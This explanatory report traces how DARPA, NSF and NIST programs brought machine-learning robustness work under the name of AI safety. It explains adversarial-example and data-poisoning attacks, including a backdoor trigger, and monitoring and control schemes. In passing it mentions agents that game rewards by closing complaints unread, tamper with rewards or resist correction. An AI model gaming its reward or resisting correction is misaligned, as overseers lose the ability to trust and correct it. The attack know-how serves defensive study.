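# How US federal research funding brought machine-learning robustness work under the name of AI safety

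## What do "robustness" and "safety" mean to the agencies that fund research on them?

Machine learning fits a model to examples instead of writing out rules, and the model can fail on inputs unlike those examples. Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data, whether by accident or because someone changed them deliberately. Between 2017 and 2024, several parts of the US government gave university researchers on robustness a reason to describe their work as AI safety. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, ran two programs in the area. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, ran one with Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. A presidential order on AI followed in October 2023. In February 2024 the National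 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, launched a consortium on AI safety. These were separate measures that differed in scope, money and legal force, and they did not all use "safety" to mean the same thing.

### Attacks and accidents

An adversarial attack is an input or training example that someone alters on purpose to make a model err. In the stock example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added an invisibly faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and an image-recognition network changed its answer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that the network classified the altered panda as a gibbon.

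The recipe is short. An image reaches the network as a long list of numbers, x. A cost function J measures how wrong the network, with its internal parameters θ, is about an image whose correct label is y. Calculus gives the direction in which each number would have to move to raise that cost, and the attacker moves every number a tiny distance ε in that direction:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

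In the 2014 demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, the attack shifts the sum by εmn. With 100,000 inputs and weights with an average size of 0.01, each input changes the sum by only 0.00007 on average, but all the changes are in the same direction, so the sum shifts by 7.

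On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, attacks with a larger ε of 0.25 made a simple classifier wrong on 99.9 percent of the images and a stronger network wrong on 89.4 percent. The main defense was and remains adversarial training, which trains the network on both clean and freshly attacked images. It reduced the stronger network's error under attack to 17.9 percent.

Attacks on machine-learning systems can be visible to people and can have physical effects. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to the subject (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists cases in which altered images caused vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs and autonomous vehicles to drive into oncoming lanes.

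Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the conditions it meets in use, and it can occur without an attacker. For example, a car's vision model might learn to detect pedestrians from photographs of dry summer streets and then have to detect them in a snowstorm. Coats are bulkier, contrast is lower, and snow hides the curb, so the model's score on summer test images is a poor guide to how many people it will miss.

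Both problems are called robustness, but a fix for natural disturbance may do nothing against an attacker. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on images with random noise of the same size as the attack. Under attack, those networks still misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 percent of images, about as many as a network with no special training. Unlike an attacker's changes, random ones mostly cancel out when a network adds them up. So it matters which kind of failure an agency has in mind. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary from their guide, while NSF's program, discussed later, covered all kinds of unusual conditions.

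Image classifiers remain easy to fool. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, tests them against a fixed set of four attack methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of its entries, the latest from 2024, with undefended models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust entry correctly classified 93.6 percent of clean images and 75.28 percent of images in which an attacker could change each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The best undefended model classified 99.5 percent of clean images correctly, almost six points more. The defended model's true accuracy on attacked images may be lower than measured, since a fixed set of attacks can miss one that would have worked.

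### Three meanings of "safety"

To an engineer, a system is safe if it never enters a harmful state. The engineer lists the harmful states (for a car, moving at speed with a pedestrian inside its stopping distance), specifies the operating conditions, and shows that the system avoids those states under all of those conditions. Assurance is the evidence and argument for that claim. A learned component makes assurance hard to give, because nobody wrote its rules and nobody can list every image a camera might produce. A vehicle, power grid or other system with at least one learned component is called a learning-enabled system.

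Machine-learning researchers often use "safety" more loosely, for whatever keeps a model from doing damage once it is in use. This meaning includes robustness and also monitoring, such as an alarm that goes off when a car's camera images no longer resemble anything in the training data. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF's synopsis of the program it ran with Open Philanthropy, uses the word in this broad sense. It defines safety as requiring robustness to extreme events, monitoring for anomalous behavior, and in some cases methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic. But NSF also wanted "end-to-end safety guarantees" that were precisely specified and backed by mathematical proof or by analysis supported by experiments, which is the engineer's standard. The same call could therefore be relevant to people who test image classifiers and people who certify aircraft software.

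The third use is narrower and concerns advanced AI systems that competently pursue goals their makers did not intend. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams, covers this problem under the heading of AI control and describes some AI failures as "failures of intent". One kind is goal misspecification, in which the training objective does not capture what people wanted. For example, a company rewards a customer-service agent for closing complaints, and the agent learns to close them unread. Another is goal misgeneralization, in which a capability that worked in training fails badly in a new situation. The guide also covers agents whose learned goals diverge from their operator's intent, and proposes containing them on the assumption that they may not be trustworthy.

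Distribution shift triggers goal misgeneralization, so the line between this narrow concern and ordinary robustness research is blurred. Researchers who study distribution shift can therefore claim in good faith to be working on part of the problem. The size of that part is debatable, because the typical experiment measures how much accuracy an image classifier loses in fog or under noise, and image classifiers have no goals.

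Robustness research could win federal money without using the word "safety." *GARD*, DARPA's summary of its program on adversarial attacks, uses the terms "vulnerability," "robustness," "defense" and "security," but not "safety."

Many papers use "safety" in the broad sense. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two scholarly databases for work on AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They closed the search on November 1, 2023, added papers found by following citations from 11 influential works, and screened 2,783 candidates down to 383, which they sorted by the risk each one addressed. Noise and outliers, meaning mislabeled, corrupted or unusual data, formed the largest of eight groups. Adversarial attacks came sixth and changing data distributions seventh. The smallest group, undesirable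 behavior, contained the work on agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and the few papers on existential risk. In a later essay, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete remedy.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of older safety engineering and that the field should define itself broadly. Their paper count supports this less firmly than it seems to, because their search terms included "robust", which favors robustness papers. They also acknowledge leaving out most preprints and all of the online forums where much of the discussion of misaligned goals takes place. They kept a paper only if its stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI. A robustness paper could meet that test with a sentence or two in its introduction, and researchers can change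 those sentences to suit a funder's call without changing their experiments.

### How money reaches a laboratory

DARPA hires program managers from universities and companies, generally for three to five years, and expects them to create their own programs. In 2021 about 100 managers oversaw a budget of roughly $3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). A manager with an idea has thirty minutes to present it to the agency's leaders and thirty more to answer their questions, according to the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021). If the leaders approve, the manager drafts a broad agency announcement, DARPA's published call for proposals, which sets the program's scope, what a proposal must contain and the criteria for judging it. DARPA calls an organization that wins an award a "performer".

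The manager can choose whether to have outside experts review the proposals. The manager also sets milestones before work begins, and DARPA can cut off a project that is not meeting them. Most projects last three to five years. Universities received 18 percent of DARPA's research spending in fiscal year 2020, or $668 million, while industry received 62 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service.

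NSF gives its staff much less freedom. Its program officers usually inherit a program, must obtain peer reviews, and choose proposals largely by the review panel's ranking. For years, NSF required at least three reviews of most full proposals. In December 2025, short of staff and behind schedule after a 43-day government shutdown, it lowered the minimum to two, according to *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), an NSF memorandum to staff. An NSF employee may now write one of the two reviews when outside reviewers are unavailable, and program officers may recommend an award without a panel discussion. NSF judged the proposals to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems under the older rules.

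These procedures lead applicants to write their proposals differently. A DARPA manager who has set a target for accuracy under attack wants to know whether a team can hit it, and calling the work safety research does little to answer that. NSF applicants write for fellow academics, who judge the proposal against the text of the solicitation. NSF can also return a proposal without review if it does not respond to the solicitation, according to the agency's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025). An applicant to a solicitation on safety therefore has to explain how the project relates to safety. The reviewers may work on similar problems and may be lenient in judging the explanation.

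An executive order reaches laboratories through federal agencies. Unlike a grant, it can direct many departments at once to write guidance, collect reports or change their procedures, within the president's constitutional and statutory powers. The effects on researchers can be mundane. NSF postponed the new edition of its proposal manual after a 2025 order on the oversight of grantmaking set off a rewrite of government-wide grant rules. But an order does not appropriate money, and a later president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with the 2023 order on AI.

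A NIST consortium has even less formal power. It brings companies, universities and other bodies together to develop test methods and common terms, but NIST's guidance in this area is voluntary, and membership comes with no research funding. Members can influence the terms and tests that other people later adopt, and these may outlast any single award.

A grant binds only its recipient, but it pays for a doctoral student's time and computing for several years of work on an unanswered question. Neither a presidential order nor a seat in a consortium provides that.

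### The instruments and the question they raise

The table lists the instruments by date. The most recent is AI Forge, a joint program of DARPA and NSF that DARPA announced in a June 1, 2026 news release, also titled *AI Forge*.

| Date | Instrument | Responsible body | Type and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Assured Autonomy | DARPA | Research program on assurance for learning-enabled systems |
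| 2019 | Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) | DARPA | Research program on defenses against adversarial attacks |
| February 2023 | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) | NSF, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Grants for foundational research on safety |
| October 2023 | Executive order on AI | The president | Instructions to federal agencies |
| February 2024 | AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) | NIST | Membership body for work on guidance and measurement |
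| 2026 | AI Forge | DARPA and NSF, with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Research program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness |

This money and attention may have changed the words researchers used, the work they did, both or neither. A laboratory that adds a page on safety to its proposal and then runs the experiments it had already planned has only relabelled its work in the funder's terms. One that starts building runtime monitors because a call required them has changed its work, whatever it calls the result. Federal calls may also have changed very little. Researchers could have picked up the language of safety from AI companies, private funders or one another, and the agencies could have written their calls in words that applicants were already using.

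## How did DARPA's Assured Autonomy program make "learning-enabled systems" a funding category?

The federal government had a plan for research on safe AI before DARPA had a program for it. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* came out in 2016 from NITRD, the body that coordinates federal computing research. Its fourth strategy concerned safety and security, and it listed four difficulties: environments can be too complex to test exhaustively, systems that keep learning after deployment are hard to predict, programmers may misstate a goal, and people's reactions to a system can change how safe it is. The civilian plan credits this list to a 2015 presentation on the Pentagon's roadmap for autonomy.

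The strategy used "safety" broadly, to cover verification, attacks on machine learning, and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", which included controlling systems that might one day rewrite their own software. But it had no special name for systems that learn, and as a strategic plan it did not itself provide funding.

NSF was already funding research on a related subject, cyber-physical systems, in which software and physical parts depend on each other, as in a car with anti-lock brakes. NSF's 2017 call for this research, which el_wehby posted as *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Program Solicitation* on the field's online forum, closed on March 6, five months before DARPA launched Assured Autonomy. In another edition of the call, NSF listed machine learning among the core research areas, along with control, safety and verification. DARPA added "learning-enabled" to NSF's established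 term, "cyber-physical systems," and gave the new category a definition, a deadline and a budget line.

### The launch and the definitions

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy on August 16, 2017, with Sandeep Neema of its Information Innovation Office as program manager. It posted the call for proposals two days later, with a deadline of October 19, according to the government contract database entry *Assured Autonomy* (HigherGov, 2017). DARPA wanted better ways to design, integrate and test "autonomous learning-enabled cyber-physical systems" and guarantee their safety and performance. One intended use was unmanned aircraft in the same controlled airspace as passenger planes, according to *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (Military Aerospace, 2017).

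The program's three main terms build on one another. *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA's summary of the program, defines a learning-enabled component as one whose behavior depends on background knowledge that it acquires and updates through a learning process while operating in a changing, unstructured environment. A learning-enabled cyber-physical system contains at least one such component. If an aircraft steers along a taxiway using a neural network that finds the painted centerline, the network is the component and the aircraft is the system. Continual assurance means that engineers provisionally assure the system's safety and correct functioning at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance in operation as the system and its surroundings change.

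DARPA deliberately defined learning-enabled components broadly. The agency said the term covered ordinary classifiers, which engineers usually train once and then freeze, as well as machines that keep learning while in use, as the wording suggests. Researchers who had been testing how image classifiers handle unfamiliar inputs could therefore take part in the program, provided they could connect the classifier to a vehicle.

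In December 2017 Neema told a reporter that "we need to build a new language to describe learning-enabled systems", according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA wants self-piloted vehicles to drive smarter* (2017). Neema had just asked what languages and abstractions researchers would use, so the remark was about engineering notation and did not claim credit for coining "learning-enabled". Other people may have used the phrase before 2017.

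### Why older certification did not fit

Engineers traditionally assure a system by following strict safety standards during development and then testing the result. In DARPA's launch statement (2017), Neema gave two reasons this would not work for learning-enabled systems. The standards were mainly for systems with a human operator, and they assumed that "the systems, once deployed, do not learn and evolve."

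That assumption matters because a certificate covers a particular design. A braking controller's test results still describe it a year later if nobody has changed its code, but if the controller adjusts its own parameters as it drives, the results describe an earlier version. Freezing the parameters removes this problem, but the roads can still change. According to Galois' *Assured Learning*, a description of one project in the program, existing civil aviation guidelines make it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to put current neural networks in a flight-control loop.

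A developer could instead try to show statistically that an autonomous vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The probability that an equally dangerous driverless fleet covers n miles without a fatal crash is about e^(−n/100,000,000). This falls below 5 percent only after about 300 million miles, so a shorter record without a fatal crash could easily be luck. After a major software change, the earlier miles might also no longer count as evidence. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for prospective applicants, cited a far higher estimate of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Simulation is cheaper, but DARPA said that it offered very little confidence about rare events with severe consequences.

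### Proof, monitoring and the assurance case

Neema instead proposed accepting that some evidence would be conditional. Engineers would prove what they could before deployment, write down the assumptions behind each proof, and have the system check those assumptions while it ran.

The first step is design-time verification. Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a range, whereas testing tries a controller on only some inputs. A toy network might have one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two internal units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), with an output of h₁ + h₂. If safety requires the output to stay below 1.5, a fast method that bounds each unit separately cannot prove the network safe. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the method shows only that the output lies between 0 and 2. The output never exceeds 1, because the two units are never positive at the same time.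 An exact method can prove this by treating positive and negative x as separate cases. But each such unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 100 of them could have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Verifying a controller also means following its effects on the vehicle. In the interview with C4ISRNET, Neema gave the example of turning a steering wheel by three degrees and wanting to know the effect three seconds later. A verifier has to calculate every position and speed that the vehicle might reach, feed those back into the network as its next inputs, and repeat. An estimate that is too loose at one step makes the next one looser, and after enough steps the calculation may include a crash that could never happen.

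The second step is run-time monitoring of the proof's assumptions. Suppose the proof assumed a speed below 10 meters per second and camera images similar to those in the training data. A speed monitor is simple to build, but an image monitor has to detect distribution shift. Work on that problem is robustness research, and Assured Autonomy paid for it directly in the name of safety. Neema listed monitors for such shifts among the research challenges, along with monitors that enforce hard safety limits. DARPA also appears to have labeled Assured Autonomy "Robustness" in a slide on its AI programs.

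The program initially aimed to guarantee safety against attackers as well. In a 2017 briefing, Neema promised to guarantee safety in "adversarial environments". DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), a budget document, refers to "uncertain environments" instead. DARPA solicited proposals for GARD in the same year, which may explain the change.

The third step joins the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to the facts supporting it. The top claim might be that an aircraft will not hit anything while taxiing. It could rest on a proof that the controller brakes in time, which could itself assume that the camera has a clear view. Engineers ordinarily write an assurance case once, but DARPA wanted a dynamic version that the system could re-evaluate in operation. If fog blocked the camera's view, the monitor would report that the assumption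 had failed, the support for the top claim would weaken, and the aircraft could slow down. Galois, which develops software verification tools, planned to write its monitors in Copilot, a programming language it had created with NASA.

### A worked example

A simplex architecture is one way to use a learned controller that nobody can fully verify. The learned controller drives most of the time, and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller before the vehicle leaves its safe set, meaning the states from which the simpler controller can still prevent an accident.

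Suppose that a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at distance d and speed v. The verified controller does nothing except brake, slowing the vehicle at a rate b, so it needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. The safe set is every combination of distance and speed for which d is at least that large. The monitor checks every T seconds, and the engine cannot accelerate the vehicle faster than a. The worst thing the learned controller can do between two checks is to accelerate at full power. The monitor therefore leaves it in charge only if

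d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b

The first two terms are the distance the vehicle would cover before the next check. The last is the distance it would then need to stop. With v at 10 meters per second, a at 2 meters per second squared, b at 4 and T at half a second, the threshold is 5 + 0.25 + 15.1, or about 20.4 meters. Braking immediately would take only 12.5 meters, so the guarantee adds almost 8 meters to the threshold. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the threshold falls to 14.0 meters.

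The proof does not refer to the network's internals. If the vehicle passes a check, it will still have room to stop at the next one, whatever the learned controller does in between. If it fails a check, the verified controller brakes at once. The vehicle has room to stop because it either passed the previous check or started in the safe set.

The guarantee holds only if the numbers are right. On a wet surface where the brakes achieve 2 meters per second squared instead of 4, stopping from 10 meters per second takes 25 meters, so a monitor that waits until 20.4 meters acts too late. The distance d is harder to get right. If a second neural network estimates it from camera images, the system's safety again depends on a learned component. Braking is also a poor fallback for an aircraft in flight.

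### Structure, money and performers

Neema divided the program into four technical areas. Three matched the steps above: design-time tools, monitoring, and dynamic assurance cases. Teams in the fourth area supplied vehicles and test problems, and DARPA barred them from working in the other three so that no organization would test its own tools. The work was to run for four years from 2018, in one 18-month phase and two 15-month phases. In the briefing's sample plan, an autonomous ship first learned to recognize other vessels and obey collision-avoidance rules, and later to trail a ship that was trying to escape.

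The briefing also contained targets, which Neema labeled as illustrations. Applicants were to propose their own measures along the same lines.

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that tools can verify | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 simple learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 of medium complexity | 100 dimensions, 4–6 of high complexity |
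| Computing overhead of monitoring | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | One-tenth as many | One-hundredth | One-thousandth |

A dimension here is a quantity that describes the system's state, such as its speed or heading. The most telling entry is the starting point for verification, which lists existing methods as unable to handle learned components.

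Assured Autonomy received $15.7 million in fiscal year 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $25.6 million for 2020, for a three-year total of about $59 million if the request was met in full. One of the larger known awards went to HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, California. According to HigherGov's *FA875018C0092*, the contract was worth $9.96 million in May 2018, when it was due to end in 2022. DARPA later extended it to September 2024 and raised its maximum value to $12.6 million. The competition drew 34 offers. The Pentagon's public notice of the award used the phrase "Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems", so by then a company could hold a federal contract to study systems under the new term.

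Universities often teamed up with companies. Galois, for example, had partners at Purdue, Rice, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Austin. SRI, a nonprofit research institute, built a set of methods called TrinityAI. Jha's *DARPA Assured Autonomy* describes it as covering interpretability, trust between people and AI, and resilience to adversarial attacks, so the research still addressed attacks after the budget description stopped mentioning them.

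### Three demonstrations

The program's first phase was over by January 2020, and DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) described tests on an aircraft, a ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle.

The aircraft test came closest to the simplex example. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the contractor SGT worked with Boeing on an aircraft that had to follow a centerline and avoid obstacles while taxiing. They used a simulator and then a small test aircraft. When the monitoring software detected an obstacle, a separate safety method took the aircraft around it. When the researchers obscured the camera feed or added noise to it, the safety method stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The Berkeley group also built VerifAI, a toolkit for analyzing systems with learned components at the design stage, including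 how they behave in uncertain surroundings.

HRL worked with the Army on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. Its researchers used their tools to find situations in which the AI should behave unsafely, then confirmed in simulation that it did. On the vehicle, a learned component sorted laser-scanner readings into ground and everything else, which let the vehicle find obstacles and drive around them. HRL had computer-checked proofs of safety for a mathematical model of its learned components, and a monitor measured how far the real vehicle departed from that model. The monitor was needed because the proofs are of little use once the vehicle stops behaving like the model.

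In the undersea test, teams from Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on a vehicle that inspected seafloor equipment without a map. The learned component let the vehicle do in one mission what would typically have taken several. This was mainly a gain in capability. It made the vehicle more useful, which is a reason to want assurance but not evidence of safety.

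DARPA described all three tests as successes, but its account omits the number of runs, the failure rates and the network sizes. The tests show that the tools could work on real vehicles in selected situations, though the results can't be compared with the targets in Neema's briefing, such as a tenfold cut in physical trials.

### What the tools could not verify

Neema warned at the start that for such complex algorithms "providing comprehensive proofs is really hard". After the first phase, DARPA still listed scale, coverage of hazards and robustness to environmental changes as work for the second phase.

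Verification is hard to scale partly because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in a system. If each dimension can take just ten values, a system with 20 dimensions has 10²⁰ possible states and one with 100 dimensions has 10¹⁰⁰. Verification tools handle whole regions of states at once instead of listing them, but the computation they need can still grow very quickly. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023), a review of the field, calls this growth in the number of states "state-space explosion" and gives it as a reason why formal methods are hard to scale. The review credits Assured Autonomy with advancing both formal methods and run-time monitoring, but adds that the remaining gaps will be hard to identify systematically until researchers work out how such methods fit into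 ordinary systems engineering.

Cameras add a difficulty that more computing power would not remove, because a proof needs a precise statement of what the component should do. For a braking controller, that statement can be a line of algebra, but nobody has an equation that picks out exactly the images containing a pedestrian. Verifiers can prove that small changes to a particular photograph will not alter the network's answer, or search a simulator for scenes that cause mistakes. Neither method proves that the network will recognize pedestrians on the road. In the aircraft demonstration, the system detected a bad camera feed and stopped.

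### From DARPA's term to NSF's title

DARPA's definitions were still in use nearly five years after the program's launch, when DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's testing office, repeated them almost word for word. By then William Martin led the program. In the same year DARPA called for proposals on AI systems that were "robust, assured, and, therefore, trustworthy", wording that presented robustness and assurance as steps toward trustworthiness. Similar language was common among academics. At a November 2022 meeting of researchers with awards from NSF's cyber-physical systems program, Nuzzo, Carlone and Wei organized a session on design, verification and certification that included a talk on "Assured Autonomy" by a Berkeley researcher (*Intelligent Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2022).

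Three months later NSF announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. In a webinar notice, NSF (2023) defined a learning-enabled system as one with "embedded machine-learning components", similar to DARPA's definition. NSF's Michael Littman told Federal News Network that the aim was software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt", which is close to continual assurance. Some of the same people were involved in both programs. The University of Pennsylvania, which had worked on the undersea vehicle, later won awards under the NSF program, according to its GRASP Laboratory.

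No known document or official confirms that NSF took the phrase from DARPA, but the matching wording, the timing and the overlap in researchers make direct or indirect borrowing likely. NSF staff could have picked it up from their own grantees, some of whom had been using DARPA's vocabulary for years, without looking at the DARPA program.

NSF also changed what "learning-enabled systems" covered. Its definition left out "cyber-physical", so a language model inside office software could count as part of a learning-enabled system. NSF opened its synopsis with AI systems that were growing rapidly and acquiring new capabilities, whereas DARPA had started from unmanned vehicles. Applicants to DARPA's technical areas had to describe a concrete test problem and plan to apply their methods to another team's vehicle.

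## What did DARPA's program on robustness against deception pay for, and did it meet its targets?

In February 2019 DARPA opened Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program on failures that somebody causes deliberately. Its Assured Autonomy program dealt mainly with unintended failures. GARD paid universities and companies to work out why machine-learning systems are easy to fool, to build defenses, and to write software for testing those defenses, which is now public. DARPA also set numerical targets for the defenses, but it does not appear to have published any scores against them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were met. Simple algebra shows that some of the targets may have been impossible to meet.

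### The problem DARPA described

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, describes an arms race that defenders were losing. Researchers had proposed dozens of attacks and defenses, but most defenses stopped only particular attacks, and new attacks soon got past them. Some theoretical work suggested that deep neural networks would always be vulnerable. DARPA wanted a theory of what makes a system vulnerable, defenses that work against broad classes of attack, and more realistic tests. It would not fund research that dealt only with specific attacks.

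DARPA called adversarial training promising because it can protect against any attack that changes the input by less than a set amount, whatever method the attacker uses. But the training was slow, and the protection depended on how the defender measured a change. For example, a network might be trained to withstand attacks that shift each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. That training would not prepare it for a sticker 20 pixels on a side, which covers less than 1 percent of a photograph 224 pixels on a side but can completely change the pixels it covers.

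Hava Siegelmann, GARD's first program manager, hoped biology might suggest more general defenses. In DARPA's press release *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she pointed to the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one. In its call for proposals, DARPA welcomed biologically inspired methods but warned that resemblance to biology was no evidence of robustness.

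### What GARD would not fund

DARPA excluded "general noise robustness" from the program, reasoning that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that random noise almost never would. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker's changes shift the sum by 7, while random changes of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.02.

This exclusion left out much of the research on distribution shift. A group studying how fog affects a car's camera had no obvious place in GARD and would have fitted better in Assured Autonomy. DARPA was not entirely consistent, since it also wrote that it wanted advanced systems to be robust to "the perturbations encountered in real-world operation". But the list of exclusions was more specific, so applicants had good reason to follow it.

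DARPA also excluded privacy attacks, such as reconstructing someone's photograph from a face-recognition model, along with data theft and ordinary cybersecurity. It would not fund defenses that only detected attacks, attacks on military systems, or work on military data. DARPA described GARD as basic research and did not expect to restrict publication of fundamental research under the program. That made GARD easier for universities to join, since academics need to publish.

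DARPA also barred performers from inventing new attacks for use in their research. They had to rely on published ones, including any that appeared during the program. If there were too few, the government would negotiate changes to a performer's work plan.

That rule limits what even a very good score could have meant, because a real attacker can study a defense and design a new attack to beat it. The team that built the test software could adapt published attacks, for example by turning a digital attack into a physical one, and later tests would give attackers full knowledge of the model. But passing would still have shown only that a defense could withstand known methods and their variations, which falls short of the guarantee in the program's name.

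### The attacks and the sensors

Every defense team had to work on still images and on audio, video or both. Work on text was optional, though some GARD-funded groups later studied language models. DARPA thought much of the earlier work had used overly simple data, so it planned image tests on the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labeled photographs. Audio teams would begin by classifying sounds and telling apart 20 speakers who shared a language and an accent. Video teams would identify and locate objects.

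Inference attacks alter the input to a trained model, as in the panda example, while poisoning attacks alter the examples a model learns from. For instance, an attacker might add a small yellow square to a few hundred training photographs of stop signs and label them as speed-limit signs. The model could then pass every ordinary test and still misread a real stop sign with a yellow square on it. A hidden fault like this, which the attacker can trigger at will, is called a backdoor. Teams could choose to defend against poisoning, inference attacks or both, and DARPA planned to add backdoors in the second phase.

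DARPA distinguished attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and all its internal parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. A blind attacker cannot test inputs on the target model, so they build an attack on another model, hoping it will also fool the target. Researchers had paid little attention to blind attacks, but DARPA considered them important because keeping the model secret does not stop them.

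Most research at the time studied attacks that altered digital images already inside the system. DARPA also wanted defenses against physical attacks, such as stickers on a street sign, and planned at least one physical test in each phase. Checking image files for tampering doesn't help against a sticker, because the sticker is really there when the camera takes the picture.

### Keeping defenders away from the test

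GARD was to run for 48 months, in one 12-month phase and two 18-month phases. DARPA expected to make several awards for theory and defenses and one for the testbed, the shared software that would run attacks against each defense. Organizations that won theory or defense awards could not work on the testbed. Assured Autonomy had a similar rule.

A government evaluator would design the scenarios and run the tests. Teams would hear about them well in advance, which was reasonable for a research program but gave them more warning than a defender normally gets. The theory teams instead had to produce publishable papers and make measurable progress on questions such as which factors make a model vulnerable. DARPA encouraged them to use the testbed but did not require it.

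### Scoring a defense

DARPA based its two main scores on four measurements of accuracy:

- N is the model's accuracy with no attack and no defense.
- P is its accuracy under attack with no defense.
- B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, which serves as the baseline.
- M is its accuracy under attack with the new defense.

The Defense Figure of Merit, or DFOM, is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers:

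DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

A score of 0 means that the defense achieved nothing, and a score of 1 means that the model did as well under attack as it had without one. The second score, Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense, or DIBD, compares the new defense with the existing one:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 percent of images, and an attack cuts this to 10 percent. An existing defense raises accuracy under attack to 40 percent, and a new one raises it to 58 percent. The new defense recovers 48 of the 80 lost points, so its DFOM is 0.48/0.80, or 0.6. The existing defense recovers 30 points, so the DIBD is 0.48/0.30, or 1.6.

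The ratios correct for the strength of the attack. DARPA warned that teams could game a simpler measure, N − M, by testing a weak defense against a weak attack. If an attack lowers accuracy only from 90 to 85 percent and a defense brings it back to 87, N − M is just 3 points, compared with 32 in the example above. But the defense has recovered only 2 of the 5 lost points, for a DFOM of 0.4.

The targets rose steeply, and the tests were to become harder at the same time.

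| Phase | Length | Main features of the tests | Image target (DFOM / DIBD) | Audio and video target (DFOM / DIBD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | One sensor at a time | Above 0.3 / 1.3 | Above 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | 18 months | Several sensors, black-box attacks, combined attacks, backdoors | Above 0.7 / 2 | Above 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | 18 months | Different kinds of sensor together, white-box attacks, defenses that adapt | Above 0.95 / 3 | Above 0.95 / 100 |

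The defense in the example, with scores of 0.6 and 1.6, would have met both first-phase targets for images and missed both second-phase targets. To reach a DFOM of 0.95, it would have needed to raise accuracy under attack to 86 percent, 4 points below the model's accuracy without an attack.

### Why a perfect defense could fail

DIBD has a ceiling that depends on the existing defense. A perfect defense restores accuracy to its original level, so M equals N. Its DIBD is then

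(N − P) / (B − P)

DIBD is the new defense's DFOM divided by the existing defense's DFOM. In the example, the existing defense's DFOM is 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. DFOM cannot exceed 1, so even a perfect new defense would have a DIBD of only about 2.67. That would have missed the final image target, which was a DIBD above 3. A new defense can meet that target only if the existing one recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy.

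A team could therefore miss the fixed target of 3 because earlier researchers had done well. DARPA wanted to use DIBD to compare results across scenarios, reasoning that a consistent baseline would account for how hard each scenario was to defend. DIBD can rank two defenses in the same scenario, because both are measured against the same baseline, but that target is easy to reach in some scenarios and impossible in others.

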